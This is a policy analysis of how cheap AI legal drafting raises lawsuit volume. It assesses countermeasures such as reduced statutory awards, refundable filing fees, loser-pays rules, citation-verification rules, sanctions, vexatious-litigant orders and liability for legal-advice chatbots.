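When legislators cut an award that has become too large, fewer people sue, a problem that Hylton and Miceli identified. In the opening example, half of the customers sued when the award was $10,000. If half still sued after a cut, the right award would be $2,000, because the expected payment would equal the $1,000 harm. But perhaps only three in ten would sue for $2,000, and the expected payment would then be only $600. If four in ten would sue for $2,500, that award would be right. Legislators can't know these shares in advance, so it would be safer to cut the award in steps and count the suits after each one.

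If a law gives judges a range of damages, as the Copyright Act does, they can make a small award for a trivial violation. But a judge who sees one case doesn't know how many other victims sued. A regulator could survey victims every few years and publish the share who brought a claim.

A legislature could also fix the total a company owes instead of the individual award. If a company did $1,000 of harm to each of 10,000 customers, it would owe $10 million, and the customers who proved their claims by a deadline would divide it. A thousand claimants would get $10,000 each, and five thousand would get $2,000 each. The company would pay for the harm it did in either case, so nobody would have to predict how many people AI leads to sue. However, a court would have to estimate the total harm, and nobody could collect until the deadline passed. The company would also have little reason to look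 for false claims, because they would take money from real victims rather than from the company.

Laws that set fixed damages for useful business activities, such as automated reminders and website tracking, need review first, because a small rise in successful suits can make those damages excessive. Wage laws can be reviewed later, because underpaying workers would remain profitable even after a large rise in suits.

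## Fees, stricter rules and sanctions as replacements for the lost barrier

Cutting an oversized award makes weak suits less profitable. Courts and legislatures can also make suing harder again by raising fees, requiring more of a complaint or punishing bad filings. The old cost barrier had little to do with merit. A $3,500 legal bill stopped both a worker with a 60% chance of recovering $4,000 and someone with a hopeless case. A useful replacement would stop the hopeless case but let the worker sue, even if she has no savings.

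### Why getting into court may not be enough

Arbel doubts that courts will be so selective. He compares the legal system to a room with a thermostat. When more cases arrive than judges can handle, judges and legislators tighten procedures or narrow rights until the caseload falls again. In 2013, for example, the US Supreme Court made it harder to win a claim that an employer had punished a worker for complaining about discrimination. The worker must prove that the punishment would not have happened without the complaint, rather than only that the complaint was one motive among several. One of the Court's reasons was that the easier test could bring more frivolous claims.

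Some of these filters stop a lot of people. Workers must take a discrimination complaint to a federal agency before they can sue. Arbel cites a study in which 16% of such complaints ended up in federal court, and his own rough match of court and agency records gives 3.6%. Neither figure shows how many of the complaints that never reached court had merit.

If AI legal work brings in more cases and courts respond with stricter rules, the number of successful claims may not rise. Suppose 100 people with similar claims sue each year and 60 of them win. AI raises the number who sue to 300, and courts tighten the rules until only 20% win. There are still 60 winners, and defendants pay no more than before, so the suits deter wrongdoing no better. The 100 people who would have sued anyway now win 20 cases instead of 60.

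Arbel's best example is the pleading standard, the test a complaint must pass to survive a motion to dismiss. Until 2007, a federal judge was supposed to dismiss a complaint only if the plaintiff could not win under any set of facts consistent with it. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, decided that year, customers accused regional phone companies of agreeing not to compete. The companies had stayed out of each other's territory, but the customers had no direct evidence of an agreement. The Supreme Court required facts that made an agreement plausible, because a looser test would expose companies to the "potentially enormous expense of discovery" and push them to settle weak cases. *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* extended the test to all federal civil cases in 2009.

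According to research Arbel cites, the two decisions hardly affected filings except among self-represented plaintiffs, who also had more of their cases dismissed. The Court was worried about the cost of discovery in huge antitrust cases, but its decisions most hurt the plaintiffs least likely to impose such costs.

The stricter test may also work less well now. Arbel compares it to "proof of work", the puzzle-solving that some digital currencies require of users to keep out fraudsters. The effort needed to write a careful complaint suggests that the person believes in the claim. But a chatbot can write a polished complaint for free, and can even invent facts that make the claim look plausible. The federal dismissal figures described earlier suggest that this was not yet common by 2025.

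So far there is better evidence for the surge that Arbel predicted than for the tightening. Judges' dismissal rate in self-represented cases has risen only slightly, and one federal proposal would make filing easier. A September report to the Judicial Conference (2026) describes draft rules, open for public comment since August, that would let self-represented people file electronically by default. Courts could set conditions, but they could no longer ban everyone without a lawyer from electronic filing unless they made exceptions or offered another electronic route. People who file electronically would not have to go to the courthouse or the post office for every document. Tightening could still come later, because courts change doctrine slowly.

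### Two past changes in the price of suing

Governments have raised the price of suing before, and two of those increases show how the mix of claims changes. If a higher price mainly keeps out weak claims, the people who still sue should win more often.

Congress passed the Prison Litigation Reform Act in April 1996 to reduce suits by prisoners, many of whom had been filing without paying. Prisoners now owe the full filing fee and pay it in instalments of 20% of their monthly income. A prisoner who receives $20 a month would pay $4 a month and take more than seven years to pay today's $350 fee. The Act also requires prisoners to use the prison's own grievance procedure before suing, and those who have had three suits dismissed as frivolous or invalid generally lose the right to pay in instalments. It caps what prisoners' lawyers can recover and restricts damages for emotional harm.

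Margo Schlanger, a law professor, found that prisoners' federal suits fell by 43% over about five years, from roughly 39,000 a year to 22,000. The number of people behind bars grew by 23% over the same period, so suits per prisoner fell by more than half. Prisoners' success rate did not rise and may have fallen.

The Act is an imperfect test of the fee's effect because it changed the fee and other rules at once, so nobody can say how much of the drop came from each. Some of the new rules also made good cases harder to win, which could hide an improvement in the quality of claims. The success rate therefore doesn't prove that the remaining claims were weaker, but it also doesn't support the idea that the Act mostly removed bad ones.

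British employment tribunals provide a cleaner test because fees were introduced and later abolished. Claims were free until 29 July 2013. After that, a simple claim, such as one for unpaid wages, cost £390 if it reached a hearing, and an unfair dismissal or discrimination claim cost £1,200. People with low incomes and little savings could apply for a reduction, and tribunals usually ordered losing employers to refund the fee. The UK Supreme Court struck down the fees on 26 July 2017 after a challenge by the trade union Unison.

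The Court found that claims had fallen by 66% to 70% in the long run, with small claims falling more than large ones. After the fees came in, a smaller share of claims succeeded and a larger share failed, the opposite of what should happen if fees screened out weak claims. Claims by individuals more than doubled within a year of the fees ending. This makes it unlikely that a better job market or the conciliation rules Britain introduced in 2014 caused the original fall.

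The filing rule explains why the fees removed good claims. Suppose a worker is owed £500 and the fee is £390, which the employer must refund if the worker wins. The claim is worth bringing only if

*chance of winning × (£500 + £390) > £390*

so the worker needs a 44% chance. But a government survey in 2013 found that only about half of successful claimants had received their full award. If half of the winners collect nothing, the worker needs an 88% chance. A manager with a 10% chance of winning £30,000 would pay the £1,200 without much hesitation.

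According to the judgment, fees also led some employers to delay negotiations to see whether the worker would pay. A worker who could not afford the fee could not credibly threaten to bring a claim, however strong it was.

Both changes mainly affected people with little money, prisoners and people who had often just lost their jobs. Most of the new self-represented plaintiffs in US federal courts pay the filing fee, so a higher fee might exclude fewer of them, but it would still favour large claims over small ones.

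### Higher fees and refundable fees

Arbel calls fees a crude lever. He objects that poor people would have trouble borrowing to pay them, even with a strong case and a likely award to borrow against, as clients of litigation funders do. A loan, he adds, also makes losing a good case much more dangerous. Few funders would lend against a $4,000 claim.

Courts can waive fees for the poor, but a higher fee then won't deter weak claims from people with waivers. About 36% of self-represented federal plaintiffs had a waiver after ChatGPT's release. A fee increase would fall on the other 64%, including people who earn slightly too much to qualify.

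A refundable fee separates weak claims from strong ones better than a nonrefundable one. Suppose a court adds $1,000 to its fee and returns it to plaintiffs who win. The worker with a 60% chance of winning would lose $400 of it on average, while someone with a 5% chance would lose $950. Both would still need the $1,000 at the start. A court could instead return the money to everyone whose complaint survives a motion to dismiss, which would be fairer to people who settle, but it would have to decide what to do when the defendant never files that motion.

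In British employment tribunals, a judge who thinks an argument has little reasonable prospect of success can already order the claimant to deposit up to £1,000 before continuing with it, after asking what the claimant can afford. A claimant who then loses for the reason the judge gave usually forfeits the deposit to the employer. This puts the cost on weak claims only, but a judge has to read the case first.

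Courts could also charge for documents rather than cases, because cheap drafting lets one person file dozens of them. A court could allow ten free filings and charge $25 for each one after that, except for replies to the other side. Donald Sauve, whose second suit over his divorce came with 50 extra filings, would have owed about $1,000, while the worker with a wage claim would owe nothing.

Neither the US nor Britain has done much to raise fees. The cost of opening a US federal case rose by only $6 on 1 December, and only Congress can change the main $350 fee. Britain's previous government consulted in 2024 on a £55 tribunal fee but lost power before introducing it, and its successor ruled out fees in 2025.

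### Loser-pays rules

With the numbers used earlier, a loser-pays rule lets in the strong $4,000 claim and keeps out the weak $20,000 one. Florida tried such a rule for medical malpractice suits from 1980 to 1985. The economists Edward Snyder and James Hughes compared claims with and without the rule and found that plaintiffs dropped more of them when losers paid. Plaintiffs who continued won more often at trial and received larger awards and settlements. Unlike the prison and tribunal reforms, Florida's rule seems to have left a stronger set of claims.

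There are reasons for caution. The data come from insurers' records of malpractice cases, which are expensive and already screened by contingency-fee lawyers. Florida's rule also excused insolvent plaintiffs, so defendants who beat them still had to pay their own lawyers. Doctors had supported the rule but came to dislike it after some losing defendants had to pay plaintiffs' lawyers very large fees, and the legislature repealed it.

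Loser-pays rules also discourage cautious people with good cases, but a cap on what losers owe would help them. If the loser of a $4,000 claim never owes more than $1,000, a worker could sue without risking her home. However, a defendant who spent $3,500 and won would still lose at least $2,500.

The American rule remains the general rule in the United States. Alaska is the main exception, where losers usually pay part of the winner's legal fees. Anti-SLAPP laws apply loser-pays rules to a narrow group of suits in which the judge has already found the claim too weak to continue.

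### Certifying citations and disclosing AI use

Courts have moved fastest on rules for verifying AI output. Connecticut's judges now require lawyers and self-represented people to check every citation, authority and piece of evidence that AI produced, or face sanctions that can end the case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. Florida's Supreme Court has adopted a rule requiring filers to certify that the sources they cite exist and are accurate (LaGrone 2026, *Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse*). The court wanted a single statewide standard because individual judges had set different requirements.

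On 20 November the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, announced that anyone filing there must certify that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, calls the rule unprecedented for a federal appeals court. From January, the court can punish violations by ignoring the affected argument, striking the document, dismissing the appeal or making the filer pay.

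A committee that advises Pennsylvania's Supreme Court proposed in October that all filers certify that they have thoroughly reviewed any AI-generated content, including summaries of the law. Sanctions would range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. Public comment closed on 24 November, and the committee can now revise the proposal or send it to the seven justices for a vote, according to Altoona Mirror's *State may require court filers to verify AI citations* (2026). Two Pennsylvania counties already require an affidavit about AI use. One county's order may not be valid, because there is no record that the county published it in the state's official bulletin, according to Evans Legal's *Westmoreland Co. Order for Generative AI*.

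Checking citations costs an honest claimant relatively little. Complaints with signs of AI drafting had a median of six legal citations per 1,000 words, so a 5,000-word complaint has about 30. At five minutes each, checking them takes two and a half hours, or $50 of the plaintiff's time at $20 an hour. Free databases hold most published American rulings, although a person without legal training may confirm that a case exists without noticing that it doesn't support the point it is cited for. A weak claim with 30 real citations passes this test as easily as a strong one. The rule therefore screens out careless filings rather than weak claims, and it saves judges and opponents the time they would spend looking for cases that do not exist.

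Disclosure requirements are less useful. Under the Northern District of Georgia's *Standing Order* (2025), anyone who used AI "in any capacity" to prepare a document must name the tool and certify under penalty of perjury that they reviewed the result. A tenant who used a chatbot to fix her grammar would have to file the form or violate the order. Filers who ignore the order run little risk, because AI detectors are too unreliable to prove a violation. And if most filers end up using AI, judges will learn almost nothing from the disclosure.

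A certificate also achieves little if nobody checks it, as happened with Connecticut's document requirements for debt buyers.

### The stalled federal rules

The rules that apply in all federal trial courts have not changed. According to the Judicial Conference report, the committee responsible for the civil rules dropped a proposal on AI "hallucinations" from its agenda in April 2026. At the same meeting it also dropped one for mandatory help for self-represented litigants.

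Six weeks later Patricia Barksdale, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, asked the committee to add one line to Rule 11, under which anyone who signs a court paper vouches for its contents. Signers would also certify that "the legal authorities exist and are accurately cited" (Barksdale (2026), in *Rules Suggestion*). She wanted to stop more judges from issuing their own orders. The suggestion is pending, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Federal Judge Proposes Rule 11 Amendment to Address Generative AI*. The argument against it is that Rule 11 already requires legal arguments to have a basis in existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, and judges have been punishing invented citations without the extra line. The new line would mainly help by giving first-time filers a warning they might understand.

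A second federal project, proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, would hold AI output that serves as an expert opinion to the same reliability tests as a human expert. An expert can cost a plaintiff thousands of dollars and a model's analysis costs almost nothing, so a strict rule would keep that part of the barrier to suing in place. A loose rule would let unreliable analyses reach juries.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings on proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Trial lawyers objected that the rule was too broad. In June the committee above it sent the rule back for more study, Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports. No version could take effect until more than three years after May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls*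 (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* attributes the delay to worries about burdening litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. Committee members were also studying a survey of nearly 1,000 judges, according to Overley's *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (2026).

Waiting to adopt a rule has some merit, since one written for the models of 2025 could be out of date before it took effect. In the meantime, each judge decides alone what to require, and self-represented people have to find out what that is.

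### Fines for invented citations

Judges can already punish a filer who cites cases that do not exist. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in the first such case to attract wide attention. In 2024 a Missouri appeals court ordered a self-represented man to pay $10,000 after finding that 22 of the 24 cases in his brief were fictitious. He said he had hired an online consultant who claimed to be a California lawyer and charged less than 1% of what a lawyer would have.

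The public tracker described earlier lists 2,203 matters involving invented citations, 1,264 of them from 2026. But Henderson reports that Damien Charlotin, who keeps a database of these cases, told reporters they have decreased worldwide this year and credited greater awareness and better models. Both can be true if the monthly number peaked early in 2026 and has fallen since, or if the tracker and Charlotin's database count cases differently. Henderson gives no figures that would show whether either explanation is correct.

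Few people who file without a lawyer appear on such a list. Even if all 1,264 matters had been self-represented cases in US federal court, which is far from true, they would equal only 3% of the 41,490 such cases filed in fiscal year 2025. The risk is much higher for someone who submits invented cases, because opposing lawyers now look for them. A careful person can avoid the fine by spending $50 to check the cases.

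Lawyers have more to lose from these fines than other filers, because their names appear in the news and a disciplinary board may investigate. The fines cannot deter a self-represented person who has never heard of the problem of false citations, and one with no money may never pay. Among self-represented people, the fines are most likely to hurt someone with some savings who trusted a chatbot, perhaps with a good claim. A judge who strikes the false citations and allows a corrected version would punish the carelessness without destroying the claim.

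Invented citations have also been an early sign to courts that nobody has checked a filing, but that sign will disappear as models improve. In the research benchmark described at the start of the report, a bad citation was already seldom the only fault. Judges will increasingly face weak claims that cite real cases correctly, and sanctions for false citations will do nothing about those.

### Orders against repeat filers

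A judge can order a person who keeps filing baseless suits to get permission before filing another. Federal judges must give the person a chance to object first, list the abusive filings and keep the order narrow. A California statute covers people who have lost at least five cases in seven years while representing themselves, not counting small claims. They may have to deposit security for the defendant's costs or ask a judge's permission to file new cases. Washington state lets victims of domestic violence ask for similar orders against a former partner who uses lawsuits to harass them, which is the situation Sophia Ficarrotta's clients face.

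Vexatious-litigant orders are the best targeted of the options because they fall on people whose claims have already failed repeatedly, and so rarely burden someone with a good first claim. But they are biased against people who represent themselves. California's test counts only cases that people lose without a lawyer, so a debt buyer that files thousands of faulty suits through a law firm can never meet it.

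Orders that require repeat filers to get permission before suing have little effect on the caseload, because most complaints with signs of AI drafting come from new filers, as Cohen-Sasson found. The orders also come late. The Florida couple who filed up to a dozen documents a day were fighting a single case, so a rule based on the number of lost cases would not have covered them. Judges can limit the number of filings within a case, as Patrick Schiltz did when he told the clerk to shred anything else Sauve sent. A restricted person can still use a chatbot to write the request for permission, or sue in another state where the order does not apply.

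### Limits on chatbots that give legal advice

Legislators could also try to restore the barrier by regulating AI providers. A New York bill introduced in 2025 would make a chatbot's owner liable for losses caused by advice that only a licensed professional may give, even if the owner had told users they were talking to a machine. The insurer Nippon Life is seeking a similar result through the courts. Its suit accuses OpenAI of interfering with a settlement, abusing the court process and practising law without a licence.

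The Federal Trade Commission has taken a narrower approach by punishing a false claim about quality. It acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether the product matched a human lawyer. The company paid $193,000 under an order that became final in 2025, but it can still offer legal help if it describes that help honestly.

Broad liability would probably make general chatbots refuse legal questions, because a company would gain little by answering a tenant's question about mould and could lose a great deal. At $20 a month per subscriber, a single $300,000 payout, the sum Nippon says it spent, equals the revenue from 15,000 months of subscriptions. Since October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies have prohibited using its products to give tailored legal advice without a licensed professional, but ChatGPT still answers legal questions.

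If AI tools refused to do legal work, they would block strong claims as well as weak ones. This would hurt people without lawyers most, whether they want to sue or need to answer a debt buyer's complaint. Determined users could still run a downloadable model on their own computers, which no company can switch off, and a harassing litigant is more likely to go to that trouble than a tenant.

It would do more good to require only that chatbots ask every user whether they have signed a settlement, when the events happened and whether a court has already ruled. These questions would catch many hopeless cases before anyone filed them, such as that of the woman in the Nippon case, who had already settled her claim. They would also help people with good claims who might otherwise miss a deadline. A legislature could protect companies from liability if their products ask these questions, so that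 the companies have a reason to keep giving legal help.

### Weak claims or poor claimants

The table shows the average gain from suing, after costs, under each option. The claims come from the filing example, in which suing costs $900 with AI's help. The third claim has a low chance of winning a much larger sum.

| Option | 60% chance of $4,000 | 5% chance of $20,000 | 5% chance of $100,000 | A person without savings |
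|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | +$1,500 | +$100 | +$4,100 | Can sue |
| Fee rises by $1,000 | +$500 | −$900 | +$3,100 | Needs a waiver |
| The extra $1,000 comes back after a win | +$1,100 | −$850 | +$3,150 | Needs a waiver |
| Loser pays, defendant spends $3,500 | +$640 | −$3,180 | +$820 | Can sue, with little to lose |
| Filer checks 30 citations | +$1,450 | +$50 | +$4,050 | Can sue |
| Limits on repeat filers | +$1,500 | +$100 | +$4,100 | Can sue, unless the order covers them |
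| Chatbots refuse to help, so suing alone costs $2,000 | +$400 | −$1,000 | +$3,000 | Loses the main source of help |

Higher fees and limits on chatbots stop the weak $20,000 claim, but neither comes close to stopping the $100,000 claim, which is no more likely to succeed. Raising the fee from $400 to $3,400 would still not stop the larger claim, and it would end the worker's suit. The loser-pays rule comes closest to stopping the larger claim. If the defendant spent $20,000 fighting it, which is more realistic, the plaintiff would lose about $14,900 on average under that rule, assuming the plaintiff could pay.

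Price-based options therefore burden small claims and people with little money, and they screen out weak claims mostly when those claims are also small. Only a refundable fee, a loser-pays rule and an order against a repeat filer burden weak claims more than strong ones. Each requires someone to decide which claims are weak, and that takes up judges' time, which the barrier used to protect.

Judges may be able to manage the extra work of screening complaints from self-represented plaintiffs who pay the filing fee. Federal judges already read complaints from prisoners and from people who sue without paying the fee, and they dismiss any that state no valid claim before the defendant has to respond. Self-represented plaintiffs who pay usually get no such review, and they account for most of the growth in self-represented suits. Roughly 25,000 of them now file each year. At an hour per complaint,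 reading them all would take about 13 full-time judges. Judges would do much of that work later anyway, since they end up dismissing most of these cases.

Having judges screen complaints before defendants respond can also hurt honest claimants, because a judge who hears from only one side may reject a good claim that is badly described. Plaintiffs would therefore need a chance to correct their complaints, which they could do cheaply with chatbots. But defendants would not have to hire a lawyer until a judge had found a claim that needed an answer. Nuisance suits win settlements because defendants want to avoid that first legal bill, so a plaintiff whose complaint failed at this stage would have no leverage to demand one.
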